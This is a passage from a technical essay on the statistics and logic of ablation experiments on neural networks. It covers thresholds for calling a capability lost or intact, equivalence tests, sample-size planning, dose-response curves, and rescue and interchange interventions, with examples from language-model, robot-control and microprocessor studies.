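The selectivity also depends on which heads the researchers kept, because they excluded some "universal" heads that affected many tasks from the results in the table. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating one such head lowered scores by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. The average for swearing and rhyming rose by 0.3, so a researcher who had used only those two tasks as controls would have called the damage specific. Excluding universal heads is reasonable when looking for specialised ones, but the results then don't show how often an important head is specialised.

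These findings are compatible with the small specificity gaps for whole components. Bair and colleagues ablated five heads out of at least 512, while Li and Subramani ablated much larger sets that included many shared MLP blocks. Both studies found selective damage for arithmetic. A model can have a few specialised heads that still depend on components every task uses. Consistent with this, Bair and colleagues found that a model performs poorly when most of the heads outside its task-specific set are removed.

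Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, had unusually well-matched controls because every participant heard the same story, *The Little Prince*, in English, Chinese or French. They used language models to predict the listeners' brain activity. Zeroing a small set of weights important to all three languages lowered the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by 60% on average. Zeroing weights important mainly to one language selectively weakened predictions for native speakers of that language. This is a three-way dissociation in how well a model's activations predict brain activity, which doesn't show whether the model can still use the language.

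Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, tested earlier claims that ablating language models can reproduce particular types of aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. They zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix at a time, in five models with about a billion parameters each. A language model then checked the damaged models' responses for 21 clinical symptoms, such as repetition and unclear meaning. For comparison, the researchers scored 6,000 samples of human speech, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia.

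Lesions in the models' MLP and attention blocks produced different mixtures of symptoms. Vague, formulaic and off-topic responses were more common after MLP lesions, while attention lesions did relatively more harm to fluency and the sounds of words. Roll and colleagues compared lesions at the same layer and severity, and the difference remained when they also matched the overall number of symptoms, so a difference in total harm can't explain it. But the two symptom profiles were only 3.7 percentage points apart, and at least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after MLP lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions.

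Some lesions produced symptoms closer to one type of human aphasia than to others, but the models differed greatly from patients in how often symptoms occurred and which ones occurred together. Matching a damaged model to the nearest type of aphasia would hide those differences. In a model with seven billion parameters, ablating a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

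## How far performance must fall to count as lost, and how high it must stay to count as intact

A researcher who compares a target task with a control task needs one threshold for calling performance after ablation lost and another for calling it intact. With a single threshold at half of the network's original above-chance performance, a task at 49% would count as lost and one at 51% as intact, even though the difference may be noise and performance on both clearly fell.

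A capability counts as lost if performance falls below one threshold, the collapse bar, and as intact if performance stays above a higher one, the survival bar. (Neither is an established term.) A score between the two supports neither claim, so the verdict should be "undetermined".

### What to measure each bar against

The floor for measuring loss should be the best score possible without the representation. Researchers usually use chance, which is right only if a network without the representation could do no better than guess. Suppose 70% of the right answers to a yes-or-no task are "yes", and a network scores 95% when intact and 70% after an ablation. With a floor of 50%, the chance level, the network retains (70 − 50)/(95 − 50) = 0.44 of its performance above chance. But it could score 70% by answering "yes" every time, and with a floor of 70% it retains nothing. A researcher can estimate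 the right floor by training a separate model on inputs that lack the relevant information.

Judging whether a task has survived an ablation requires comparing performance with both the intact network and a network with matched random damage, because even slight damage impairs some networks. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ablating attention heads that seem to have a role in logical reasoning with ablating random heads that don't. In the Qwen3 models, ablating the heads with a role lowered accuracy far more. In Mistral, accuracy fell sharply either way. If a control task drops below the survival threshold in a network like Mistral, the drop is weak evidence about the component under test. Lowering the threshold would only relabel a damaged task as intact, so it is better to use a gentler intervention, such as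 ablating fewer heads.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that nothing changed. With few items, even a large drop may not be significant. If a network answers 18 of 20 questions correctly, and an ablation turns four of those answers wrong and corrects none, accuracy falls by 20 percentage points, but the exact test for paired results gives p = 0.125. A researcher who counted "no significant drop" as survival could therefore make any capability appear intact by testing it on few enough items.

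An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that performance is intact. The researcher first sets a margin m, below which she will treat a change as negligible. She then assumes that the true change Δ is at least m in one direction or the other, and checks whether the data rule this out. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against Δ ≤ −m and one against Δ ≥ m. At the 5% level, both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies entirely between −m and m. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the slightly stricter 95% interval.

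A non-inferiority test keeps only the lower limit and tests whether the score has fallen by less than the margin m. This is enough for the survival bar, because an improvement doesn't count as a loss. If the bar is a retained fraction of 0.85, m is 0.15 times the clean score's distance above chance.

When judging whether an effect is absent, the width of the interval can matter more than the size of the estimate. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) tests whether position distorts the results of a benchmark for sycophancy, a language model's tendency to defer to its user. In free-form answers from the model Qwen3-4B, the estimated effect was 0.7 percentage points and the test excluded effects larger than 4.5 points, so the paper calls this a confirmed null. In a multiple-choice version with fewer items, the estimate was −7.8 points and the test could exclude only effects larger than 15.2 points.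 The paper calls this result unresolved because the data are consistent with both a real effect and no effect.

### A worked example with 400 items and with 100

Suppose a four-choice test has a chance level of 0.25, and a researcher sets the collapse bar at a retained fraction of 0.15 and the survival bar at 0.85. She converts each bar into a score with

bar = chance + fraction × (clean score − chance)

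For now, treat the clean scores as known. She calls the target lost if the upper limit of its ablated score is below the collapse bar, and the control intact if the lower limit of its ablated score is above the survival bar. For an ablated score p on n items, the one-sided 95% limits are approximately

p ± 1.645 × √( p(1 − p)/n )

| | Target | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 0.90 | 0.88 |
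| Ablated score | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Retained fraction | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Bar to clear | below 0.3475 | above 0.7855 |
| Limit with 400 items | 0.338 | 0.810 |
| Limit with 100 items | 0.375 | 0.780 |

Scores from 400 items support the conclusions that the target has collapsed and the control has survived, but the same scores from 100 items support neither.

At these scores, the target needs at least 252 items and the control 123. Researchers should plan for more, because the observed score will vary around the true one. If the target's true ablated score is 0.30, a test with 400 items will show a collapse about two times in three. Raising that to four times in five takes about 580 items.

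The researcher also has to estimate the clean scores. An error in a clean score moves the collapse bar by only 0.15 times that error, but it moves the survival bar by 0.85 times. Using the same items before and after the ablation can more than offset this added uncertainty. Suppose the network gets 82% of the control items right in both runs, 6% only before the ablation and 2% only after it. If the two runs used separate sets of 100 items, the standard error of the ablated score's distance from the survival bar would be about 0.046. It would be 0.037 if she knew the clean score exactly. With the same 100 items in both runs, it is about 0.027, which is small enough that the control would clear the bar after all.

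Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a planning formula for paired tests of this kind. To have an 80% chance of showing that two versions of a network are equivalent within a margin m, when their true accuracies are equal, a researcher needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

items, where d is the share of items that only one of the two versions gets right. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, compressed models typically had d = 0.14, so a margin of two percentage points requires 2,164 items. Treating the two runs as independent samples would raise that to 7,727.

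Singh also shows that a small net change in score can hide many changed answers. Two compressed versions of one model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematical word problems. Yet 9.1% of the problems were solved only by the first version and 8.5% only by the second, so these differences almost cancelled out. An ablation could likewise change many answers on a control task while leaving the average score intact.

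### Combining the two verdicts

Each task can collapse, survive or remain undetermined, which gives nine possible results.

| | Control survives | Control undetermined | Control collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target collapses | The network needs the component for the target but not for the control | The network needs the component for the target, but the damage may be generic | The damage may be generic, or both tasks may need the component |
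| Target undetermined | The target partly survives, or there are too few items to tell | No conclusion about either task | The control depends on the component; no conclusion about the target |
| Target survives | Neither task needs the component | The target does not need the component; no conclusion about the control | The control needs the component but the target does not |

These entries assume that the replacement was suitable and that the ablation removed what it was meant to remove. "Does not need" means that the capability can survive without the component, though the model may have been using the component for the target task until a backup took over. If both tasks survive, the researcher should check that the ablation did anything. If the target survives but the control collapses (the bottom right cell), there is stronger evidence that the target can do without the component, because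 the collapse shows that the ablation had an effect.

If performance collapses on both the target task and the control task, the network needs the component for the target task, at least compared with whatever replaced it. But the result doesn't show whether the component is specific to the target task or needed by the whole network. Random ablations, a weaker intervention or a better-matched control task may help distinguish the two.

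A target can be undetermined because its confidence interval crosses a bar, in which case testing more items may resolve it, or because the interval lies wholly between the two bars, in which case more items won't help. Suppose the target in the worked example had scored 0.60 on 400 items. Its limits would be 0.56 and 0.64, well above the collapse bar of 0.3475 and well below its survival bar of 0.8025, so the loss would be real but partial. A researcher can report the size of the loss and look for the source of the remaining performance, such as a backup route or information that the erasure missed.

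### Floors, ceilings and the choice of metric

It is hard to show that a capability has collapsed if it was weak to begin with. If a network scores 0.35 before ablation and chance is 0.25, a retained fraction of 0.15 puts the threshold for collapse at 0.265. Even if the ablated score is exactly 0.25, the researcher needs about 2,260 test items to show that it is below the threshold, compared with 54 if the network scored 0.90 before ablation.

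Huang used log-probability because accuracy can miss damage near its floor or ceiling, but the two metrics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same ablation. Suppose a network picks the more probable of two answers and gives the right one a probability of 0.99 on every item. If an ablation lowers that probability to 0.51, accuracy stays at 100%, while log-probability falls almost to its value at chance.

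| Metric | Clean | Ablated | Guessing | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Log-probability (nats) | −0.010 | −0.673 | −0.693 | 0.03 |

After an ablation, a network can keep its full accuracy while the log-probability it assigns to the right answers collapses, because it still ranks those answers first but by a margin so thin that a slight disturbance could reverse it. Thresholds for calling a capability lost or intact that were chosen for one metric therefore don't apply to the other. Log-probability also has no lower limit, so the retained fraction can fall far below zero on items where the network becomes confidently wrong, and a few such items can dominate the average.

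### Four definitions of collapse in one robot study

Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, studied tasks lost during training rather than through ablation. They continued training a robot-control network on seven simulated tasks at once and watched for tasks that it stopped being able to do. They set a single threshold for loss, at half of each task's original success rate, and applied it in four ways that they had fixed in advance.

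The network practised with random noise added to its movements. In some runs the noise was fixed, and in others a controller adjusted it. The table shows how many of the seven tasks counted as collapsed.

| Training run | Average of the last five evaluations | Last evaluation only | Two evaluations in a row | Any evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, run 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Fixed noise, run 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
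| Fixed noise, run 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Adaptive noise, runs 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive noise, run 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first run, the network had lost four tasks or all seven, depending on the definition. The counts differ partly because performance really did fall and recover during training, and probably partly because of noise, since each evaluation gave the robot only 30 attempts per task. In the third run with adaptive noise, one task needed six successes to meet the threshold. The robot succeeded five, ten and then five times in the last three evaluations, so one more success would have changed the task's final classification.

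Half of the original success rate is also a lenient threshold for collapse. The chance of completing these tasks by luck is near zero, so a task whose success rate fell to 49% of the original would have a retained fraction of about 0.49, in the middle of the band used in the worked example. The threshold may be reasonable as an early warning that training is going wrong, but falling below it would not show that a capability is gone.

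Yardımcı and Çoğurcu separate two further sources of variation, the evaluation seed and the training seed. When they rescored one set of weights four times, changing only the evaluation's random seed, average success rates ranged from 0.548 to 0.629. The three fixed-noise runs, which had different training seeds, averaged 0.316, 0.472 and 0.510 over their last five evaluations. More attempts at each task would reduce the variation from evaluation seeds but not the variation from training seeds.

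More items are enough for a claim about one trained network, but a claim about what such networks generally need requires several training runs. By the averaged definition, at least one task collapsed in two of the three fixed-noise runs and in none of the three adaptive runs, which gives p = 0.400. With so few runs, even a collapse in every fixed-noise run and no adaptive run would give only p = 0.100. With four runs per method, the same split would give p = 0.029.

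### Sorting robot skills by target and control

A second robot study comes closer to the decision table because it sets separate bars for the target and the controls. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, tried to delete single skills from a robot-control network by editing its weights. They trained a copy of a base network on one skill, took the difference between the copy's weights and the base network's, and subtracted it from a network that could do ten skills:

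edited weights = original weights − α × difference

A target skill counted as suppressed if the robot succeeded in at most 20% of attempts after the edit. The other nine skills served as controls and counted as preserved if their average success rate was at least 40%.

| Result at α = 1 | Target | Average of controls | Number of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | at most 20% | at least 40% | 5 |
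| Resistant | above 20% | any | 3 |
| Global collapse | at most 20% | below 40% | 2 |

Wang and colleagues checked how much their sorting of skills depended on the threshold for counting controls as intact. The number of skills in each category was the same at thresholds of 30%, 35% and 40%. At 45%, one skill moved from separation to global collapse because its controls averaged 43.9%.

The rule has no undetermined band between suppressed and resistant, and with 20 attempts per skill it arguably needs one. After "put the cream cheese in the bowl" was deleted, the robot still succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts. That 15% rate counts as suppressed, but its 95% interval extends to about 36%. "Put the bowl on top of the cabinet" counts as resistant at 30%, with an interval from about 15% to 52%. Both intervals contain the 20% threshold. Retraining can also move a skill across the threshold. Wang and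 colleagues repeated the training behind the edit to delete "open the middle drawer", and the three versions left success rates of 0%, 70% and 5%.

Averaging performance across the control skills also hides serious losses. Each of the five edits that met the separation rule reduced at least one control skill to 5% or less. An engineer who wants to remove one skill without breaking others should set a minimum for the worst control as well as for the average.

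An edit of the same size in a random direction left the drawer skill at 75%, so size alone does not explain the damage to that target skill. But the random edit also cut another skill from 95% to 40%, so some losses among the control skills may not depend on an edit's particular direction. On a second network, the researchers excluded one skill from the count because it succeeded only 10% of the time before any edit.

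Even a score of 0% measures only what the network can do now, not how quickly it could relearn the skill. When Wang and colleagues retrained the network that had lost the drawer skill, it succeeded in 85% of attempts after 250 steps, while a network that had never learned the skill was still at 0% after the same training.

### Testing many components or many controls

Each test at the 5% level can give a false verdict. If a researcher ablates each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small in turn, and every ablation leaves the target exactly at the collapse bar, about seven will appear to push it below the bar by chance. Dividing the 5% by 144 keeps the risk of any false collapse below 5%, but it raises the 1.645 in the formula for the limits to about 3.39, so the target in the worked example would need about 1,070 items instead of 252.

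A researcher who claims a specific loss only when the target capability collapses and every control stays intact does not need to correct for multiple tests. If the combined claim is false, at least one of its parts is false, and the test of that part has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. This limit no longer holds if she tries several controls and reports only those that stay intact.

### Fixing the bars before seeing the results

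A researcher who sees a retained fraction of 0.18 before choosing a threshold can call it a collapse by setting the threshold at 0.20. Pre-registration prevents this. She records the task, metric, replacement, number of items and thresholds before she runs the test, and discloses any later change. If she needs a pilot to choose sensible thresholds, she should run the real test on different items.

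A small change in the equivalence margin can change the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language-model designs by prediction loss. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten at 0.03 and 0.05. The paper also tested a design that was expected to differ, and the interval for that difference ran from −0.041 to −0.025. Even this design would have counted as equivalent at a margin of 0.05, so that margin was too wide to be useful. Researchers running collapse tests could check their thresholds in the same way, on a component already known to matter.

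The choice of margin also needs to be justified. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses five percentage points because the differences it considers important are between 30 and 48 points, and it repeats the tests with margins of three and seven. A margin calculated from the results is less informative. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) notes that such a figure only shows which effect sizes the data exclude, and that the result is inconclusive if the figure is larger than any defensible margin.

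Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none came with a numerical margin, set in advance, for how much difference would still count as equivalent. The sample is small and concerns compression rather than ablation, but a claim that a control task survived ablation is also a claim of equivalence.

A null result does not show that a capability survived, even if the test was pre-registered. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested whether small code-writing models benefit from information about their own errors. Under a rule fixed in advance, the information had to beat first a baseline without it and then a placebo with the same format but no relevant content. The placebo has the same role as a matched random control in a collapse test. Models with an add-on trained on error information solved eight problems, the same number as models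 without an add-on. İşcan states that the results are not evidence of equivalence, because the study didn't test for it.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The limits in the worked example assume that the researcher fixed the number of items in advance. If she checks after every 50 items and stops as soon as the target's limit falls below the collapse bar, each check is another opportunity to find a collapse by chance, so the true error rate is higher than 5%.

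Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts a solution from sequential statistics to patching and ablation experiments. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of items, that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability. A researcher can look as often as she likes and stop whenever she likes. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version extends either side of the average by

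bₙ = √( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) ), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

The total error allowed is δ. The nth check is allowed an error of 6δ/(π²n²), so each check gets a smaller part than the one before. The parts add up to δ because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6.

This freedom makes the limits wider. With 400 items and δ = 0.05, bₙ is 0.142, so the target's upper limit rises from 0.338 to 0.442 and the collapse is no longer established. Establishing it would take about 4,700 items if the ablated score stayed at 0.30. Asiaee also describes "betting" sequences, which become narrower when the scores vary little. In the paper's experiments, these reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30. The ordinary limits are enough if a benchmark has a fixed set of items and the researcher will run all of them.

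Researchers also change what they sample as they go, often by looking for more cases like those where a claim failed. The plain average then covers harder cases than the original claim did. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by its probability under the original sampling rule divided by its probability under the new one.

### Whether curves should replace bars

Any threshold is partly arbitrary. No theory of neural networks favours a retained fraction of 0.15 over 0.10 or 0.20, and two components with retained fractions of 0.14 and 0.16 may do almost the same thing but be classified differently. One alternative is to report how tightly the data bound the effect. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin at which its equivalence test succeeds, which readers can compare with whatever margin they consider important.

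Another response is to vary the strength of the intervention and report a dose-response curve. For an ablation, a researcher can mix the live activity with its replacement,

S_λ(x) = (1 − λ)S(x) + λs₀

and raise λ from 0, where the component is untouched, to 1, where the ablation is complete. The curve shows whether performance declines gradually or fails suddenly, and whether the target fails before the control.

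Wang and colleagues' results for the drawer skill show how much we can miss by testing at only one strength. They used three other skills as controls.

| Strength of the edit (α) | Success on the target | Average success on the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 77% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 38% |
| 1.3 | 0% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0% |

By the study's thresholds, the target is resistant at an edit strength of α = 0.5, separate from the controls at 0.6 and 0.7, and part of a global collapse from 1.0 onwards. A researcher who tested only α = 1.5 would conclude that the edit is generic, rather than fairly specific as it appears at 0.7. All eight skills tested at α = 1.5 fell to 0% under their own edits, including the three that had resisted at 1.0, so a strong enough edit makes almost any target look dependent.

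The case for reporting curves is strong, but they can't replace thresholds entirely. An engineer deciding whether a dangerous capability is gone has to act on some level of performance, and leaving the level unstated doesn't make the decision less arbitrary. Intermediate doses complicate the results, because a half-ablated component produces activity that later layers may never have received in training, and a backup may become active partway along the curve. Curves also let a researcher choose a dose after seeing the results, so she should name in advance the dose at which she will apply the thresholds, or choose it on one set of data and test it on another.

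For each of the five suppressible skills, Wang and colleagues chose the lowest edit strength that brought the target to 0%, then tested that edit from new starting positions. All five targets stayed at 0%. The controls kept 78% of their original performance under the best edit, but only 4% under the edit that deleted the cream cheese skill. At α = 1, the cream cheese edit had left the target at 15% and the controls with 64% of their performance. Bringing the target to 0% required α = 1.25, which also removed almost every other skill.

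## What more is needed to call a necessary component the mechanism

In the best case for a collapse test, the target capability collapses, performance on the control tasks doesn't, and a newly trained probe can no longer recover the information. The network then needs the component for that capability in particular, but we still don't know whether the component is part of the mechanism, because the test hasn't shown what the component does.

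### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer, and treated running each of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as a capability. They forced one transistor at a time to stay switched on, which freezes it rather than removing it, and counted a capability as lost if the chip never drew the game's first frame.

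| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to one more than the chip's 3,510 transistors.) Each of the 186 transistors is necessary for only one of the three games, but Jonas and Kording describe the conclusion that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors as "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game. A fault in one of them stops only one of the three games because of how those programs happen to use the chip, and it might also stop a fourth game. The test covers only what the chip does before the first frame appears, so it shows whether a game starts, not whether it can be played.

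A true description of such a transistor would give its place in the circuit, for example as part of a gate that combines two binary digits into a sum and a carry. That description holds whichever program is running, and an engineer can use it to predict what a fault would do to a program nobody has tried.

One reply is that games are the wrong tasks, and Jonas and Kording largely accept it. They say the experiment would have meant more if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation, or if they had controlled which code it was running. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argue more generally that researchers should usually break a behaviour down into its component processes, through experiments on the behaviour itself, before they study how the brain carries them out.

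Better tasks would correct the label. If one task used only addition and another only moved data, a fault in the adder would stop the first but not the second, and "adder transistor" would be a roughly accurate label. But the failure wouldn't show how the chip adds. Disabling a transistor that computes the carry would stop addition, and so would disabling one that only switches the adder on. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with a faulty display all have damage to the video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she doesn't know how the computer works.

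The reply is also harder to apply to a neural network. Engineers know that a processor contains adders, so they can write a program that only adds. Nobody knows in advance which operations a trained network uses, so any task meant to isolate one of them relies on a guess about the mechanism.

### Restoring the activity

In a rescue test, the researcher ablates a component, puts its activity back, and checks whether the capability returns. Restoring all of the activity recreates the intact network, so the capability always returns. The test is informative only when the researcher restores part of the activity, such as the activity at certain words.

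Quirke restored ablated attention heads at either the prompt tokens or the answer tokens and measured the fraction of the damage this repaired. For the leading head in Qwen's clock-time task, restoring activity at the prompt repaired 0.82 of the damage and restoring it at the answer repaired 0.06, so the model needs this head mainly while it reads the question. The leading head for arithmetic showed the opposite pattern, with 0.02 repaired at the prompt and 1.00 at the answer. Ablation alone would not have shown this difference in timing.

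However, a component with a purely permissive role, such as G in the gate circuit, also passes a rescue test.

A rescue can also appear to succeed because the researcher checks only that the symptom is gone. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for lesions that make a model's writing resemble the speech of people with aphasia. The experimenters asked 11 models to retell Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, and ablated attention heads until a classifier assigned a probability above 0.5 to the intended kind of aphasic speech. They found 54 lesions that met this threshold.

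They then tried to undo each lesion by removing a direction from the residual stream after every block. The direction was the model's average activity as it read patients' transcripts minus its average for healthy speakers. After this removal, the classifier no longer detected the intended kind of speech for 53 of the 54 lesions. But removing random directions had the same effect for 50 or 51 of them, and 52 of the 53 answers produced by removing the lesion's own direction were scrambled text. Almost any disturbance moved the model away from aphasic speech, but hardly any made its speech normal.

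Restoring heads was similarly unspecific. A median of 83% of the heads in a lesion could each undo it when restored alone while the model read the prompt, but the classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as scrambled and only 13% as normal speech. The search makes this fragility likely because it pruned each lesion until restoring any one head would lower the classifier's probability to 0.5 or less. A rescue is therefore convincing only if it returns performance to the intact network's level and matched random interventions do not.

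### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

In a stricter test, the researcher predicts a particular wrong answer. She first writes down the algorithm she thinks the network follows, including its intermediate results, and says which component holds each one. Then she patches a component's activity from one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. Researchers call this patching an interchange intervention.

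The theory behind it is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set out in general form. Let N be the network, H the proposed algorithm, Z an intermediate result in H, and S the component that is supposed to hold Z. For a base input b and a source input s, the hypothesis predicts

N(b; S = S(s)) = H(b; Z = Z(s))

On the left, the network runs on b with S set to the value it has on s. On the right, the algorithm runs on b with Z set to the value it has on s. If the two sides agree for every pair of inputs, swapping the value of S affects the network's output in the same way that swapping the value of Z affects the algorithm's. Real networks rarely match the algorithm on every pair, so researchers report the share of pairs on which the two sides agree.

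Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks one component holds the sum of the first two. The base input is 1 + 2 + 3 and the source input is 4 + 5 + 6.

| What the component holds | Predicted answer after the interchange |
|---|---|
| A constant that the network needs in order to run | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| The second number | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 |
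| The final answer | 15 |

Zeroing the component could destroy the capability in all four cases, but the interchange distinguishes them. An answer of 12 is especially good evidence because it is wrong for both the base and the source, so generic damage would seldom produce it.

As with other kinds of patching, the test can't distinguish a network that calculates 4 + 5 from one that has memorised the sum, even when every prediction comes true. To tell them apart, the researcher has to add the intermediate steps to her algorithm and test them too. She can therefore confirm a mechanism only at the level of detail she has written down. If she searched through many directions to find one that fits, she also needs to test it on new pairs of inputs.

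As the OR circuit showed, a component can also pass a patching test without being necessary. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, explains why in a simplified network whose decision depends on whether a score is positive or negative. If component i adds cᵢ(x) to the score on input x, then

effect of patching = cᵢ(source) − cᵢ(base)

effect of ablation = −cᵢ(base)

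The effect of patching a component depends on how its contribution differs between two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on its contribution to one of them, so the size of one effect doesn't bound the size of the other. Suppose a score is the sum of two components, each contributing −0.5 on the base input and +1 on the source input. The base score is −1. Patching either component raises it to +0.5 and flips the decision, but ablating either one raises it only to −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged. In one of Khemais's small trained transformers, patching a single MLP block flipped the answer in 85% of cases, but ablating the same block left 57% of answers correct.

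### Interventions that work through a dormant route

An interchange can even succeed with a direction that the intact network doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that patching a subspace can change a model's output by activating a parallel pathway that is dormant in normal operation.

Suppose the right answer, y, is either 1 or −1. A network carries y along its main route, and one of its layers also holds two other numbers, c and d. The number c always equals y, but no later part of the network uses it. The number d is always 0, but changing it can change the output, which is the sign of y + 3d.

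Suppose a researcher tests the diagonal direction, which mixes c and d equally. On an input with y = −1, the pair (c, d) is (−1, 0). Patching in the diagonal component from an input with y = 1 changes the pair to (0, 1). The output becomes the sign of −1 + 3, so the answer flips to positive, as she predicted. Ablating the diagonal turns (1, 0) into (½, −½) and (−1, 0) into (−½, ½), which makes every answer wrong. The direction passes both an interchange test and a collapse test, even though the intact network does not use c, and d never varies.

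Khemais notes that this illusion passes the usual checks for both sufficiency and necessity. In the example, two further checks would expose it. A new probe could still read y from c after the ablation, so the ablation didn't remove the information. Patching or ablating c or d separately also does nothing, which would be strange if the diagonal were part of the route. In a real network, though, the researcher must find out how to split the direction before testing its parts.

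### The pattern of errors after ablation

The mistakes a damaged network makes can also be evidence about its mechanism. Khemais trained small transformers to look up values in a list of key-value pairs. In format A, the question contains the key itself. In format B, it contains a substitute, which the network must convert back to the key before looking up the value. A marker in the question shows which format applies.

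A network that could no longer tell the formats apart but could still look things up would apply one rule to every question, so it would either wrongly reverse the substitution in format A or fail to reverse it in format B. General damage would scatter the answers instead. One of the five networks made both of these specific errors, depending on how much Khemais ablated.

| Ablated | Format A | Format B |
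|---|---|---|
| One attention head | 93% reverse a substitution that isn't there | 96.3% correct |
| The same head and the MLP block in its layer | 99.7% correct | 97.7% fail to reverse the substitution |

Unlike a drop in accuracy alone, these results show that the network could still look up values but could no longer choose between two rules. They also show that it is unsafe to name a component after the task that collapses when it is ablated. After the first ablation, a researcher would conclude that the head is necessary for format A but not for format B. Ablating more of the same layer then restored format A and destroyed format B.

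Khemais's simplified network helps to explain the reversal. Take two matched questions, one in each format, and let m be the average of their scores before the ablation. A positive score means that the network takes the question at face value, and a negative one that it reverses the substitution. After the ablation, the scores are

format A: m − q + r/2

format B: m − q − r/2

Here q is the average amount that the ablation removed from the two scores, and r is the remaining difference between the formats. If q and r are both zero, the two scores equal m, and the sign of m decides which rule the network applies. Two ablations that meet these conditions must therefore collapse in the same direction, whichever components they include. The larger ablation didn't meet them, because its q was about 6.3 in magnitude, compared with 4.2 for m. This shift, common to both formats, was large enough to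 change which rule the network applied. The direction of the collapse depended on the shift, so it doesn't show which format the components served.

It is unclear how common such reversals are. Khemais found eight smaller cases in a network trained on a second task, but they involved only two pairs of questions, and all the networks were tiny and trained on artificial data.

A pattern of errors can also be a product of the search that found it. Some of the lesions in the aphasia study imitated Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and others imitated Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. On prompts that the search hadn't used, the lesioned models showed the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. Lesions of any kind still lowered the models' median score on 15 short questions from 8.5 correct to 4. The lesions had impaired language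 in general, and the resemblance to a particular aphasia was confined to the answer the experimenters had used to select them. A researcher who wants to use errors as evidence should predict them for new inputs before looking at the results.

### Moving the operation to a new prompt

Quirke's transfer test uses prompts that differ mainly in the requested operation. If a head's activity specifies addition, copying it from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Quirke tested this in three language models with seven or eight billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and five families of tasks: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as odd or even, ordering dates, and adding or subtracting clock times.

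Quirke began with the usual steps, finding groups of up to five heads whose ablation damaged one family more than the others, training simple classifiers to read the task from the heads' activity, and running the rescue test. Some heads passed all three tests. The table shows the results of moving the activity of several of these heads into a prompt that asked for the opposite operation.

| Model and task | Damage repaired by restoring prompt activity | Change in log-probability of the source prompt's answer |
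|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama, number properties | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison (first head) | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison (second head) | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 1.02 | +0.001 |

Only the clock-time head had a sizeable effect in the right direction. The source answer gained 1.209 nats, making it about 3.4 times as probable, but this doesn't show that the operation was transferred. The source answer gained even more, 1.338 nats, in the control, where the source prompt asked for the same operation as the target. Other kinds of wrong answers also became more probable. Quirke therefore concludes that the head's activity carried broad context, not the operation.

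Eight heads or groups of heads passed the rescue test at the prompt and went on to the transfer test, where none transferred the operation cleanly. We can conclude that no such signal exists only if the test could have detected it, so Quirke ran two positive controls.

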